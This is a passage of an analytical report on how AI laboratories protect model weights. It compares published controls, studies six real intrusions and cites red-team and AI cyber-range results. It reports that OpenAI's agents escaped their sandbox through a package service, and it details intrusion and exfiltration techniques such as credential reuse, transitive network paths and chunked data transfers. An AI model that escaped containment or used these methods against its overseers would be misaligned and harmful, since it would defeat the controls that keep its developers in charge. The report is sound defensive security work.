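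| Part of the redesign | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted model code | Required |
| Two independent layers of network isolation around that code | Described as in place |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs, apart from the cached service | Described as in place |
| Gateways and firewalls that jobs can't modify | Described as in place |
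| Fewer outbound destinations for research clusters in general | Under way |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services | Under way |
| More sensors on host machines | Under way |
| Regular attacks on the boundaries by OpenAI's own models | First assessments under way, tools in development |
| A company-wide tool for stopping evaluations | In development |

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) is more cautious. It says the company had "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements. The strictest rules applied to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a then-unreleased model. Many Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments. The "in place" entries in the table may therefore apply only to jobs that had already moved.

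OpenAI has also changed its view of private links, which it treated in 2024 as a way to avoid the internet. These links keep traffic off the public internet, but they don't make the service at the other end safe. The 2026 technical report includes them among the connections that can create a transitive path, and during the response OpenAI deleted the private links between its research containers and its web cache.

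OpenAI's redesign fixes the right problem for agent testing, but it is for a sandbox, which contains untrusted code, rather than an enclave, which protects weights from everything outside it. OpenAI wants "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if an attacker takes over a whole cluster, and that would also make any weights in the cluster harder to steal. OpenAI's plan doesn't include details of where the weights are, who can read them or whether a fixed cap limits how fast data can leave. An alarm for unusual volume is weaker than a cap because someone has to respond to it, and OpenAI was slow to respond to its alarm on 19 July.

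### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic published its first detailed account in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 protections. The company identified six routes to its weights: employees' devices, outside software and suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, the gradual expansion of a legitimate user's permissions, and the removal of data. The standard practices it listed included network segmentation and decoy systems that reveal intruders who access them.

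Anthropic also tightened control over code in repositories that contain weights or security software. Each change needs a cryptographic signature, named teams own the critical parts, and some changes need additional reviews. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time but makes the model part of the process that protects its own weights. A laboratory would therefore want a person to review any change to the enclave's rules.

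In the same document, Anthropic said it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". The admission is useful because an exception for even one team may leave open the route an intruder needs. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any affected the weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic's first risk report listed ten notable controls. Two limit how data leaves, by capping outbound bandwidth and banning the writing of weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Six restrict access by requiring a second person's approval, hardware security keys, approved devices, approved software, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and approved network locations. The other two are central security monitoring and network segmentation.

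In a one-sentence entry on segmentation, Anthropic says it isolates environments of different sensitivity from one another, so that an intruder who compromises a less sensitive system can't easily move from there to others. This isolation and the bandwidth caps on the "secure computing environments" that hold weights suggest a broad enclave, or several, with the accelerators inside, but that is an inference. Anthropic has not published how many segments it has, whether training and serving share one, or which services connect them to the research network.

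The August 2026 risk report again lists ten controls, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the approval rule. An outsider can't tell whether the controls have acquired more exceptions or Anthropic has become more careful about describing the ones it already had.

Later that month, Anthropic published the results of the security effort it had begun in April. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, internal services must verify one another's identity before communicating, and fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain weights. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic.

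These are among the most relevant controls for an enclave. But OpenAI had published a default-deny rule two years earlier and its agents still escaped, so how well Anthropic's boundary works depends on which services it still allows.

Anthropic's roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, includes a goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version doesn't include the full list, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has met this goal. Anthropic has added physical security and platform security to the goal because it is building more of its own data centres and running more machines without a cloud provider's software. By 1 January 2027, it also aims to have central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage. After building a prototype of an isolated research environment,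 Anthropic plans to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

### The attackers Anthropic excludes

In May 2025, Anthropic designed its level 3 protections to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, and states that attack many targets at once. It excluded sophisticated insiders, about ten very capable non-state groups, and states that target the company specifically. These exclusions were still in place in February 2026. Level 3 therefore covers less than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to withstand insiders who already have access.

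Anthropic has changed its explanation for excluding state attackers. In the 2025 policy, it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. In the February 2026 report, it said that defending against capable states and sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made. The newer explanation is more worrying because it would still apply if a model became useful to a hostile state.

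By August, Anthropic also warned that protecting model weights would probably get harder. ai.rud.is summarises three reasons: the company keeps adding computing sites of uneven security, models improve faster than defences, and better protection against misuse makes stealing the weights more attractive. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop the most capable attackers.

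Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Once a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as level 3. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level at which a full weight enclave appears. It recommends the same for models that could automate the work of large research teams, and for those models it also wants developers to guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

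Anthropic has not promised this alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped to catch up on security, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some merit, since a thief who wants a dangerous model can steal it from whichever laboratory has the weakest security. But it is weaker when one laboratory's model is well ahead of the others, because a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere. It also supports worrying about the pace of development more than it justifies leaving a particular set of weights exposed.

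### Google DeepMind's targets and Google's general controls

Google DeepMind sets its security targets in the Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The first version gave examples such as locking down checkpoint storage and stopping people outside the core research team from accessing raw weights on their own. Later versions refer to RAND's security levels instead.

The third version, from September 2025, recommends security controls roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argues that one company's security helps much less if its competitors don't match it.

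These targets are not evidence of what the companies have built, and only the last one clearly calls for a weight enclave. Anthropic claims more than SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons, because its level 3 protections are also meant to stop organised criminals and corporate spies.

Google has published much more about the security of its data centres in general. In 2019 it described BeyondProd, its approach to protecting the services that run there. Services verify one another by workload identity, whatever network they are on. Google was doing this on a very large scale years before most AI laboratories existed.

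Binary Authorization for Borg, which Google described the same year, controls what software may run on Borg, the system that starts jobs on Google's machines. If an engineer writes a program that would read sensitive data, a second engineer has to review the code, and a trusted build system builds the program and records where it came from. When someone tries to start the program, Borg checks that record against the policy for the service. If the program fails the check, Borg can let it run and raise an alarm, or refuse to start it. Refusal prevents the engineer from reaching the data alone by running a private version of the program.

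If Google applied these controls to Gemini's weights, it would have two important parts of an enclave. But both descriptions predate Gemini by about four years and cover production services in general. Each service has its own policy, so the policy for a research system that runs hundreds of unfinished experiments a day might only raise an alarm about something that a customer database's policy would block. The descriptions don't show whether Gemini's checkpoints are in a separate segment, whether the strictest policy protects them or how fast data could leave.

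### Audits and outside reviews

Anthropic reports the most outside checking. By May 2025 it held SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2 attestations and certifications. These required auditors to examine how the company manages security, but they don't measure how hard it would be to steal a model. Outside auditors also reviewed the early design of the level 3 controls and made suggestions that Anthropic called important. The company regularly hires penetration testers, who attack its systems with permission. It also requires partners that host its models to run such tests, keep the models logically separate and control who can approve a deployment. It has not published the auditors' suggestions or how far the testers got.

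METR read unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, obtained further evidence that wasn't public, and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). It later reviewed the unredacted February report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes an appendix on weight security (METR, 2026). Both reviews concerned the risk that a model would sabotage its developer's work. They are good evidence that Anthropic didn't use redactions to hide weaknesses in its argument about that risk, but reading a description of a network boundary doesn't test whether it can be crossed.

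According to Maginative, OpenAI had internal and external red teams test its research infrastructure in 2024 and was considering which compliance standards to adopt. CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, the outside reviewers of the July 2026 incident, examined what had gone wrong but not whether the redesigned boundary would work. Google Cloud's security certificates don't show how Google DeepMind stores its weights.

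### How much secrecy is reasonable

Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. The second reason is strong, because a thief who knew how much data triggers an alarm could stay just below that amount, and an intruder with a list of unresolved exceptions would know where to start.

But a security claim is hard to judge without some detail. Two laboratories could both truthfully report that they limit outbound data, even if one limit would let a thief copy a model's weights out in an afternoon and the other would make the theft take a year. Similarly, the strength of a rule requiring a second person to approve access depends on how many programs are exempt.

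Secrecy also helps least against the intruder an enclave is meant to stop. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, so someone who takes over an employee's laptop may be able to read it, and a good boundary should still hold when the attacker knows how it works.

Laboratories could publish more without revealing much sensitive detail. They could state roughly how long it would take to copy out their largest model, what share of weight-holding systems each control covers, and how often outside testers reached the weights, withholding the details until staff had fixed the problem. OpenAI's incident report is a good precedent. It explains how agents got through several layers of defence, and OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaws before publishing the report.

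A laboratory can give an independent reviewer full access to details that have to stay secret and let the reviewer publish a verdict. Anthropic's policy aims for at least one reviewer who is expert, candid and disinterested. Readers would learn little from the verdict about the security of the weights unless the reviewer had tested the network boundary around them and was free to report that it failed.

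### The three companies compared

"Undisclosed" in this table means that the documents described above don't settle the point. Dates show when a company or the press described a control, which may be long after the company introduced it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment boundary | Private links for unreleased weights (2024); two layers of network isolation around high-risk model code (August 2026); current boundary around weights undisclosed | Isolation between environments of different sensitivity (February 2026); layout undisclosed | Google's services verify one another whatever network they are on (2019); segment for Gemini weights undisclosed |
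| Access approval | Several people approve access to unreleased weights (2024); current rule undisclosed | A second person approves each request, for a limited time (May 2025); some details redacted | Google requires code review for sensitive production services (2019); not confirmed for Gemini weights |
| Outbound limit | Approved destinations and volume alarms (August 2026); any cap on speed undisclosed | Bandwidth caps (May 2025) and default-deny rules (August 2026); speeds undisclosed | Undisclosed |
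| Encryption in use | Proposed for the industry (2024); own use undisclosed | Co-wrote a design study; own use undisclosed | Undisclosed for Gemini weights |
| Stated attackers | Undisclosed | Most non-state attackers; excludes targeted state attacks, about ten very capable groups and insiders with access to weight systems (February 2026) | Set through RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 depending on the model's abilities (September 2025) |
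| Outside testing | External red teams (2024); results undisclosed | Certifications, design audits and penetration tests (May 2025); detailed results undisclosed | Undisclosed for Gemini weights |
| Date of latest document described | August 2026 | October 2026 | September 2025 |

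## Intrusions that reached the most protected segment, and some that did not

A laboratory's publications can't show whether its boundary would stop a capable intruder, but attacks have tested those of other organisations. In four well-documented cases, intruders reached something the victim had tried to keep separate: the login secrets of the security company RSA, the control networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, the backups of the password manager LastPass, and Microsoft's corporate email and source code. Intruders also got into the internet company Cloudflare and the networking company F5, but reportedly reached only some of the important systems.

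### RSA's seed store, 2011

RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new six-digit code about once a minute. As Ladkin (2021) explains in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, the system a user logs in to can generate the same codes. The token and the system both calculate them from a secret number called a seed. RSA kept a store of its customers' seeds, and anyone who copied it could work out codes without the tokens.

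The intruders were Chinese spies, according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. They first emailed employees of RSA's parent company, EMC, one of whom opened an attached spreadsheet that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. The seeds were on a separate server inside the company's network. The intruders collected usernames and passwords from the machines they had taken over and used them to log in to others until they reached the seeds. They copied the seeds remotely, so that server must have been reachable from the rest of the network.

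An RSA investigator, Todd Leetham, almost caught up with the intruders three or four days after he began tracking them. By then they had spent nine hours sending the seeds to a server outside the company.

Sophos reports that RSA announced the theft on 17 March 2011 and acknowledged that the stolen information could make customers' SecurID logins less effective. In June, after confirming that attackers had used the information against the arms company Lockheed Martin, RSA offered to replace customers' tokens, which would make the old seeds worthless.

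### The Ukrainian control networks, 2015

An electricity distributor has an office network for email and accounts, and a control network for the equipment that opens and closes circuit breakers. The attackers started in the office networks. In the summer of 2015, staff received emails with attachments that asked them to "enable content", and those who agreed installed malware, according to E&E News' *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University says the attackers became active at least six months before the blackout.

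A firewall separated the two networks, but staff could cross it through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote work. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) explains that the attackers stole logins from the office networks and used them on the VPN, which apparently didn't require a second factor such as a hardware key. They then operated the breakers with remote-access tools and the distributors' own control software.

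On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*. eWeek's *Hackers infiltrated Ukrainian power grid months before cyber attack* reports that they also erased much of the power companies' data, which slowed the investigation. The operators restored power within a few hours by switching to manual control, which in effect disconnected the infected computers from the grid (Insurance Journal, 2016).

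This case is the most similar of the six to a weight enclave in a connected laboratory. The distributors had a restricted network but left a way in because their staff needed one. The firewall may have worked as intended, since the attackers had valid logins and used the permitted route. They also had months to learn how the equipment worked before they did anything an operator would notice.

### LastPass's backups, 2022

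LastPass keeps its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022 it ran its main systems in its own data centres and stored backups on AWS. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes in detail how an attacker copied those backups.

Downloading the LastPass backups required an AWS access key and the backups' encryption key, which LastPass kept in different places. LastPass stored the encryption key, itself encrypted, with its source code. Four senior engineers had the key to decrypt it in their work password vaults. According to My TechDecisions, a separate, secured system that LastPass used to coordinate backups could also have provided the keys.

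The intruder started on a LastPass software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. The repositories contained the encrypted backup key but not the means to decrypt it. After an alert revealed the intrusion on 11 August 2022, LastPass began to rebuild the affected environment and replace exposed credentials. It did not replace the backup key because it believed the key was still safely encrypted.

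The next day, someone took over the home computer of one of the four engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films and music. The regulator can't confirm that this was the same person or group. Malware recorded the engineer's master password, and the intruder used a stolen cookie, which marked the device as trusted, to get past the second login check. The master password opened both the engineer's personal and work vaults because LastPass let employees link them.

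LastPass told the regulator that employees could enter its internal network remotely only with a company laptop and a VPN that required a second factor. The intruder got around this boundary because the engineers could open their work vaults over the internet from their own computers. Computer Weekly quotes LastPass as saying that the intruder chose the engineer because of the security controls on LastPass's data centres, which would mean that those controls deterred a direct attack.

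Between 16 and 18 August, LastPass replaced its AWS access keys. This did little good because staff put the new keys in the engineer's vault, and the intruder exported the vault's contents on 20 August.

The intruder copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September. The backups contained the email addresses of about 1.6 million people in the UK alone, and the password vaults of 1.2 million. The passwords had another layer of encryption, to which only the customers held the keys, and the regulator saw no evidence that anyone had read them. However, LastPass warned that the intruder could try to guess customers' master passwords, and someone with a copy of the vaults can keep trying for years.

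AWS raised alerts on 15 and 22 October, when the intruder attempted unusual actions. The first alert went to an email list made up almost entirely of staff at a sister company, and LastPass's security team didn't hear about it for 18 days. LastPass saw no activity by the intruder after 26 October, but nobody had interrupted the copying, which ended more than a month earlier. The regulator fined the company £1.2 million, mainly for letting senior staff open work vaults on personal devices and link those vaults to their personal ones.

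### Microsoft's email and source code, 2023 to 2024

Microsoft had an old test tenant, an area of its cloud with its own accounts, separate from the one its employees used for email. In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an account there that had no second factor. The US and UK governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the group tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being locked out.

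The separation between the two tenants failed because a forgotten test application still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Midnight Blizzard took over the application, created several more, and used the original to give the new ones permission to read corporate mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the group on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it got in. By then, the group had read the email of senior leaders and of staff in security, legal affairs and other departments. In its first announcement, Microsoft (2024) reported no evidence that the group had reached production systems, source code or AI systems.

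Microsoft (2024) updated part of that account in March, reporting that the group was using passwords, keys and other secrets from the stolen emails and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some were secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. The group was also guessing passwords up to ten times as often in February as in January. Microsoft still had no evidence that anyone had compromised the systems it runs for customers, but the update doesn't mention AI systems.

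Microsoft cut off the original access in January but still described the attack as ongoing in March. Midnight Blizzard got in with a weak password and an old permission, whereas Storm-0558 had needed a stolen signing key to read email in Microsoft's cloud a few months earlier.

The forgotten application is the most useful lesson for a laboratory. A reachability graph that includes only network connections would have missed this route, which consisted of permissions. The graph therefore needs an arrow from each account or application to everything it can log in to, and to every account whose permissions it can change. An intruder can also get further by reading email, without breaking anything else. If an engineer has ever emailed a colleague a password for the weight store, anyone who reads the research network's mail may find it.

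### Cloudflare, November 2023

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta, which provides login services, and used a stolen token to get into Cloudflare's Okta account. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a quick response had contained the attack. But Cloudflare had failed to replace four of the thousands of leaked credentials, because staff believed nobody was using them.

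On 14 November, an intruder began trying the four credentials, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. The credentials did not work on Cloudflare's login system or customer dashboard. One worked on a cloud environment for an app marketplace, a separate segment with no route to customer data or the main network. From 15 November, the intruder used others to get into the internal wiki and bug database, and later the source code system.

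The intruder was looking for a way further in. They opened 202 of almost 200,000 wiki pages and 36 of two million bug reports. These covered subjects such as remote access, ways around the second login factor, replacing secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta attack. The intruder also gathered 76 code repositories, many about backups, identity and managing the main network. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the repositories had left the company and assumed they had.

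On 22 November, the intruder installed software on the wiki and bug database server to keep access to it, and tried to reach other systems from there. Access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys stopped every attempt, including attempts on the build system, the network configuration and the monitoring tools. Cloudflare had failed to enforce one access rule, which let the intruder try to get into a server in a new data centre in São Paulo, but that attempt also failed. The company found no evidence that the intruder had reached its main network, customer databases, encryption keys or AI models.

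The intrusion ended because the intruder set off an automatic alert by adding a stolen account to a group of administrators. The intruder made the change at 15:58 on 23 November, and the alert went off two minutes later. Staff disabled the account within 35 minutes, and the last sign of the intruder came the next morning, ten days after the first probe.

The Cloudflare intrusion is the best evidence among the six cases that an internal boundary can stop a capable attacker. Cloudflare believes a state was behind it, and the intruder spent days reading about the company's defences and gained persistent access to a server inside its network. CrowdStrike investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. But the intruder had persistent access to the server for less than two days, and a more patient one might have waited for another forgotten credential.

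Cloudflare also wasn't sure the boundary had held. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and restarted every machine in its main network with fresh software. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

### F5, disclosed in October 2025

In October 2025, F5 disclosed that hackers working for a state had maintained long-term access to its systems. F5 makes BIG-IP, products that direct traffic to applications and protect those applications. Its customers include 85% of the Fortune 500.

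The most detailed account of how the hackers got in is a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), which relies on unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. The hackers got in in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against its own advice to customers. They then moved to the infrastructure that ran F5's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. F5 discovered them on 9 August 2025, about 20 months after they got in.

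In its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US financial regulator, F5 reports that hackers reached the environment where it develops BIG-IP and a system where engineers share knowledge. They took part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed. F5 found no evidence that they had reached two of its cloud services (Distributed Cloud and Silverline) or the source code or development environment of its web server software, NGINX.

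The evidence that the boundary protected those products is weak. F5 has not explained what separated them from the BIG-IP environment, or whether the hackers ever tried to reach them. One of Bloomberg's sources says hackers commonly go silent for long periods to outlast companies that delete their logs after about a year. If F5 deleted its logs on that schedule, a lack of evidence about early 2024 may only mean that the records are gone.

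Outside reviewers checked a different claim, that nobody had tampered with F5's source code or the way it builds and releases software. The security companies NCC Group and IOActive supported that finding, according to F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *AL25-014 Security Incident impacting F5* (2025) repeats the company's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, wrote that the company's controls had been "uneven—strong in some places and not in others". That description would fit either a boundary that worked or an attacker who never needed to cross it.

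F5 believes it has removed the hackers, and had seen no new activity by the time of the filing. It has since put CrowdStrike's monitoring software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network. Laboratories should consider doing the same for the firewalls and gateways around an enclave, because an intruder inside an unmonitored device can be hard to notice.

### Four ways to cross

The table covers four methods: stolen credentials, tools meant for administrators, connections the victim trusted, and flaws in the device that protects the boundary. For Cloudflare, it shows how the intruder reached the internal tools and tried to go further.

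| Case | Stolen credentials | Administrator tools | Trusted connection | Flaw in a boundary device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Logins from infected machines | None reported | Route from the company network to the seed server | None reported |
| Ukraine | Staff logins for the VPN | Remote-access and control software | VPN into the control network | None reported |
| LastPass | Master password and the keys in the vault | None reported | Home computers could open work vaults | None reported; the flaw was in home media software |
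| Microsoft | Guessed password, then secrets from email | Permission to grant access to mailboxes | Test application with corporate access | None, according to Microsoft |
| Cloudflare | Four credentials left over from the Okta attack | Administrator access to the bug database | Outside services' access to internal tools | One unenforced rule, which didn't let the intruder in |
| F5 | None reported | Virtual machine infrastructure | None reported | Vulnerable F5 software exposed to the internet |

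Five of the six cases involved both credentials and trusted connections, and the sixth involved neither. The two occur together because an intruder needs both a login and a connection over which some system will accept it. Administrator tools appear in four cases, although the intruders at Cloudflare and F5 seem to have used them mainly to keep access they already had.

Of the six intrusions, only the one at F5 is reported to have depended on a flaw in a boundary device, which let the hackers in from the internet. F5 hasn't disclosed how they got from the virtual machines to the BIG-IP development environment. Such flaws can also open an internal boundary, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they exploited a package service. Six prominent cases can't show how common each method is in general.

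Most of the missing controls were ordinary. A second login factor would have made the attacks in Ukraine and on Microsoft harder, and LastPass could have blocked access from personal computers. At Cloudflare, a complete list of the credentials in use would probably have kept the intruder out. These cases support Karnofsky's worry about neglected basics. A laboratory could build a strict boundary around its accelerators and still lose the weights through a forgotten service account.

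But fixing these faults would not have stopped the intruders from trying other routes. Midnight Blizzard is a state agency with many other methods, and LastPass's intruder turned to an engineer's home when the data centres looked too hard to breach. A more realistic hope is that each fix slows the intruder and makes detection more likely, as happened at Cloudflare.

### How far the cases apply to model weights

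RSA's secrets were tiny compared with a model. Each SecurID token has a 128-bit (16-byte) seed, and more than 40 million people used the tokens, according to *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, a set of slides from Boston University. If each person had one token, all their seeds would fit in about 640 MB. With an egress limit of 100 kB per second, copying out every seed would have taken less than two hours, compared with 231 days for a 2 TB model.

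But intruders often have much longer than that. The table below shows how much data could leave at 100 kB per second in the time each intruder had.

| Case | Time available | Data that could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 10 days, from first probe to last activity | 86 GB |
| LastPass | 34 days of copying | 294 GB |
| Microsoft | About 7 weeks before detection | About 420 GB |
| Ukraine | At least 6 months before the blackout | At least 1.6 TB |
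| F5 | About 20 months before detection | About 5 TB |

Intruders could have taken a trillion-parameter model compressed to 125 GB in every case except Cloudflare's, and F5's hackers could have taken the full 2 TB file more than twice. These are upper limits, because they assume that the intruder reaches the weights on the first day and can use the whole cap. An intruder who sends data constantly is also easier to notice than one who stays silent for a year. Even so, the cases suggest that a laboratory can't count on noticing an intruder within a month, so a cap that delays theft by only a few weeks would be too high.

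LastPass is the best comparison for size, because the intruder took backups covering millions of customers rather than only a short list of keys. Small keys gave access to those backups, which were stored elsewhere. A laboratory that keeps encrypted checkpoints in the cloud has the same weakness. An intruder could send a 32-byte key out of the enclave despite any egress limit, then download the checkpoints from a storage service the limit doesn't cover. The limit therefore has to cover the encrypted copies too.

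Weights are also harder to protect than keys because a company that sells access to a model has to keep them loaded on a large number of accelerators day and night. An intruder who takes over any set of accelerators that holds all the weights may be able to copy the model. RSA, by contrast, probably needed its seed store only when it supplied tokens or replaced a customer's records, so it could in principle have kept the server disconnected the rest of the time. At LastPass, only four people needed the decryption key. Archived checkpoints are more like RSA's seeds, and a laboratory can keep them offline.

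The Ukrainian attack is a poor guide to weight theft. The attackers wanted to operate the equipment and didn't need to copy out a large file, so an egress limit wouldn't have stopped them. The attack is more relevant to sabotage, in which an intruder enters the enclave to alter a model or ruin a training run.

RSA could also replace its tokens, and Cloudflare could replace thousands of credentials, so that the stolen ones no longer worked. A laboratory could not disable stolen weights this way. RSA, LastPass and F5 all responded after the intruders had taken what they wanted, which would be too late to protect a laboratory's weights.

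## Measuring how often internal boundaries hold

Six well-known intrusions can't show how often an internal boundary stops an intruder, because nobody has counted all the attempts. A company that stops an intruder at an inner firewall has little reason to announce it, and Cloudflare's detailed account of such a case is unusual.

Suppose intruders attack the inner boundaries of 100 companies and get through 10 of them. Half of those 10 companies notice and publish an account, and so does one of the 90 whose boundaries held. The public record then contains five failures and one success, so a reader might put the failure rate at 83% when it is 10%. A company that relies on its own records can underestimate the failure rate, because it counts every crossing it failed to notice as a success.

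Planned tests avoid some of these problems, because the testers know how many attempts they made and what each one reached.

### What CISA's red teams reached

A red team imitates a real intruder to test an organisation's defences. CISA (2023) described a test at a large critical infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. In July 2024, CISA published a report on a test at a federal agency (CISA, 2024), and that November it published *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, about a test at another critical infrastructure organisation.

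| Test | Starting access | Sensitive systems reached | Not reached | What stopped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation, 2022 (about three months) | Two office computers, through phishing emails | None, although the team controlled three workstations used to reach them | Two specialised servers | A second login factor at one server; lack of time at the other |
| Federal agency, 2023 (five months before the team revealed itself) | An unpatched web server and, separately, a phished workstation | All of a segment running the Solaris operating system; the agency's most important Windows servers; a partner organisation | The Windows network from the Solaris segment, at first | Lack of Windows logins |
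| Infrastructure organisation, published in November 2024 (about three months) | A back door left over from earlier security testing | Six sensitive systems, administrators' workstations and three of four target network ranges | The fourth range, a private network of industrial equipment | The team found no path to it |

All three teams took over a domain controller, the server that handles logins for a Windows network. CISA says this is not unusual for its red teams. A weight enclave that accepted the same logins would have been at serious risk. Three tests are a small sample, though. Even if the true success rate were only 37%, all three would succeed about one time in 20.

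The inner boundaries did better than the login systems. At the first organisation, the two target servers were on separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with local firewalls. CISA lists this separation as a strength. But when time ran out, the team had a plan it considered viable for one server and had not yet tried to bypass the second login factor on the other, so three more months might have changed both results.

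The same organisation had a weaker boundary at one site, where only domain controllers could cross between a public and a private network. The team took over the domain controllers and used them to cross. A reachability graph would have revealed this transitive path.

At the federal agency, the team could not get from the Solaris systems into the Windows network because it lacked a password. The firewalls might not have stopped it, since staff later discovered that several around the Solaris systems were misconfigured or switched off. Once the team had obtained Windows logins by another route, it showed that it could cross between the two networks without detection. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have reached the Windows network from the Solaris side with more time. The agency's most sensitive Windows servers had no noticeable extra protection, so the test did not measure how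 well a strict boundary around them would have worked.

Segmentation held best in the third test, where the team searched for a path to the industrial equipment and didn't find one. The team also controlled administrators' workstations for several weeks, hoping someone would carry one into a more sensitive network, but never gained access that way. It did reach a screen that staff use to monitor the equipment, through the computer of someone who was allowed to see it. The equivalent in an enclave would be an intruder who can send prompts to a model but can't copy its weights.

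After CISA told the third organisation's defenders about the flaw that had let the team in, they cut the team's access back to four machines. The two sides then agreed that the defenders would watch the team without blocking it, so some of its later successes met little resistance.

### How much the defenders noticed

At the first organisation, nobody detected the team during the main phase. The team then deliberately did 13 things that should have provoked a response, and 10 of them produced none. These included sending 1 GB of fake sensitive data out of the network.

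The federal agency's security team also missed the intrusion for five months. Some system administrators spent weeks investigating odd activity on the Solaris systems but didn't tell the security team. On the Windows side, a fault in one of the red team's tools produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring didn't flag it as unusual. At 8 GB a day, a 125 GB copy of a trillion-parameter model would take 16 days to send out.

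The third organisation probably blocked a 1 GB transfer, but the team then got the same amount out in 100 MB blocks. Defenders cut off the destination some hours later. This is a reason for an enclave to cap the total data leaving over a day or a month, as well as the size of any single transfer.

If real intruders had done the same at the first two organisations, both break-ins might have been missing from breach statistics. This makes it risky to compare published breaches with published tests, and the tests are also a selected sample. The two infrastructure organisations asked CISA to test them, and CISA decided which results to publish. The first had what CISA calls a mature security posture, so it may have been better protected than most.

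### AI agents on simulated networks

Human red teams are expensive, and an organisation may get only one attempt a year. An AI agent can attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, many times from the same starting point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful results on how often internal boundaries hold.

Its range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and there are no active defenders, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

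| Range and date | Defences | Completed runs | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Weak, with nobody responding | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10; GPT-5.5 2 of 10 | Not published |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | The same | Newer version of Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Not published |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Weak, with nobody responding | Newer version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | Not published |
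| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Hardened, with automated protection but nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none | $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra; $429 for GPT-6 Astra |

The April results come from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), which notes that no model had completed the test before Mythos Preview. The May results are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI has published costs for some earlier models that didn't finish The Last Ones. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

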